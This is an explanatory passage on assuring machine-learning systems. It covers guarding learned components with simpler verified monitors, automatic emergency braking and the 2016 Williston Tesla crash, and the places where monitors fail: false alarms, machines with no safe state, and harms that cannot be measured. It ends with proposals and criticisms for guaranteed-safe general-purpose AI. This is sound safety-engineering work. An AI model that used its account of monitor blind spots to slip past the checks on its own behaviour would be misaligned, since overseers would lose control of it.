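Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and Rushby apply similar reasoning to systems that use machine learning in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system, and they consider it infeasible to understand learned components well enough to make up the difference. They therefore want to trust these components as little as possible and guard them with successively simpler systems, the last of which is conventional and well understood.

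They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They see value in both and expect real systems to combine them, because a guard also needs information about its surroundings.

Auto GCAS can rely on a stored terrain map because mountains don't move. A driverless car has to recognise other road users, usually with neural networks. If a network fails to detect a lorry, a guard that checks the car's plans against the network's output will approve a plan to drive into it, even if the guard has been formally verified.

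One remedy is a guard with its own simple sensor. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking, which can combine radar with ordinary control laws. They think engineers can give strong assurance for such a system under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour.

Conditions outside that range can be fatal. In May 2016 a Tesla using automated steering and speed control drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that the automation was not designed to recognise crossing traffic, and that the emergency braking did not activate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites that investigation. It builds on earlier attempts to apply Simplex to perception, with a simpler obstacle detector backing up the learned one.

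Bloomfield and Rushby also consider a car that correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. To avoid this, they propose an intermediate system with a different learned model, which would detect the unidentified object earlier and have the car change lanes. This system only has to reduce how often the car needs emergency braking, not guarantee safety. They expect its mistakes to be somewhat independent of the main system's, but acknowledge that the benefit of such diversity is hard to demonstrate in any particular case.

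### Where a monitor cannot help

A false alarm can be dangerous if the fallback carries a risk. Suppose an emergency braking system prevents one serious crash in every 10 million miles but also brakes for no reason once in every 10,000 miles, or 1,000 times for each crash prevented. If one in 1,000 of these false alarms causes a serious rear-end collision, the system causes as many serious crashes as it prevents. The two-channel argument does not cover this, because it concerns only failures to act when action is needed.

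The more a fallback has to do, the harder it is to keep it simple enough to prove correct. A train can stop and a reactor can shut down, although the reactor still needs cooling afterwards. Other machines have no safe state to switch to. An airliner over the ocean has to keep flying for hours, so its fallback must be able to navigate and land. An insulin pump can stop briefly without harm, but stopping for too long can kill the patient.

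A monitor also needs a limit on something it can measure. Height above the ground and distance from a wall are suitable, but nobody can write a formula that separates good medical advice from harmful advice in every case. Even in a physical system, the limit may miss part of the harm, just as a score that counts only crashes misses injuries from violent turns.

### Proposals for general-purpose AI

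These difficulties are greatest for general-purpose AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers cannot anticipate the specific hazards of a language model when they do not know where people will use it. They think guards can enforce very general rules, such as those about law and ethics, but only weakly.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework for much stronger guarantees. The framework requires a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system's behaviour meets the specification in that model. In principle, this extends the method behind the ground-collision monitor to much broader tasks.

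Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects more specifically that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough, or measure its present state well enough, for proofs to give strong guarantees about the harms people fear most. Supporters can reply that the framework also allows weaker, probabilistic guarantees, and that an incomplete model can still be conservative. This reply is most convincing for a limited system such as a power grid, whose behaviour engineers already model, and much less so for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because any harm depends on what those people believe and do.

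A general-purpose model is easier to guard when it controls a machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data. The model might interpret instructions and plan a robot's route, while a monitor switches control to a verified controller if necessary. The monitor can keep the robot below a certain speed without interpreting the instructions.

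Engineers can also guard an AI system that produces programs or designs instead of movements. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest passing this output to an independent verifier and returning any counterexample to the model for another attempt. The verifier can take hours, whereas a ground-collision monitor has about a second. A rejected program harms nobody because it has not yet run.
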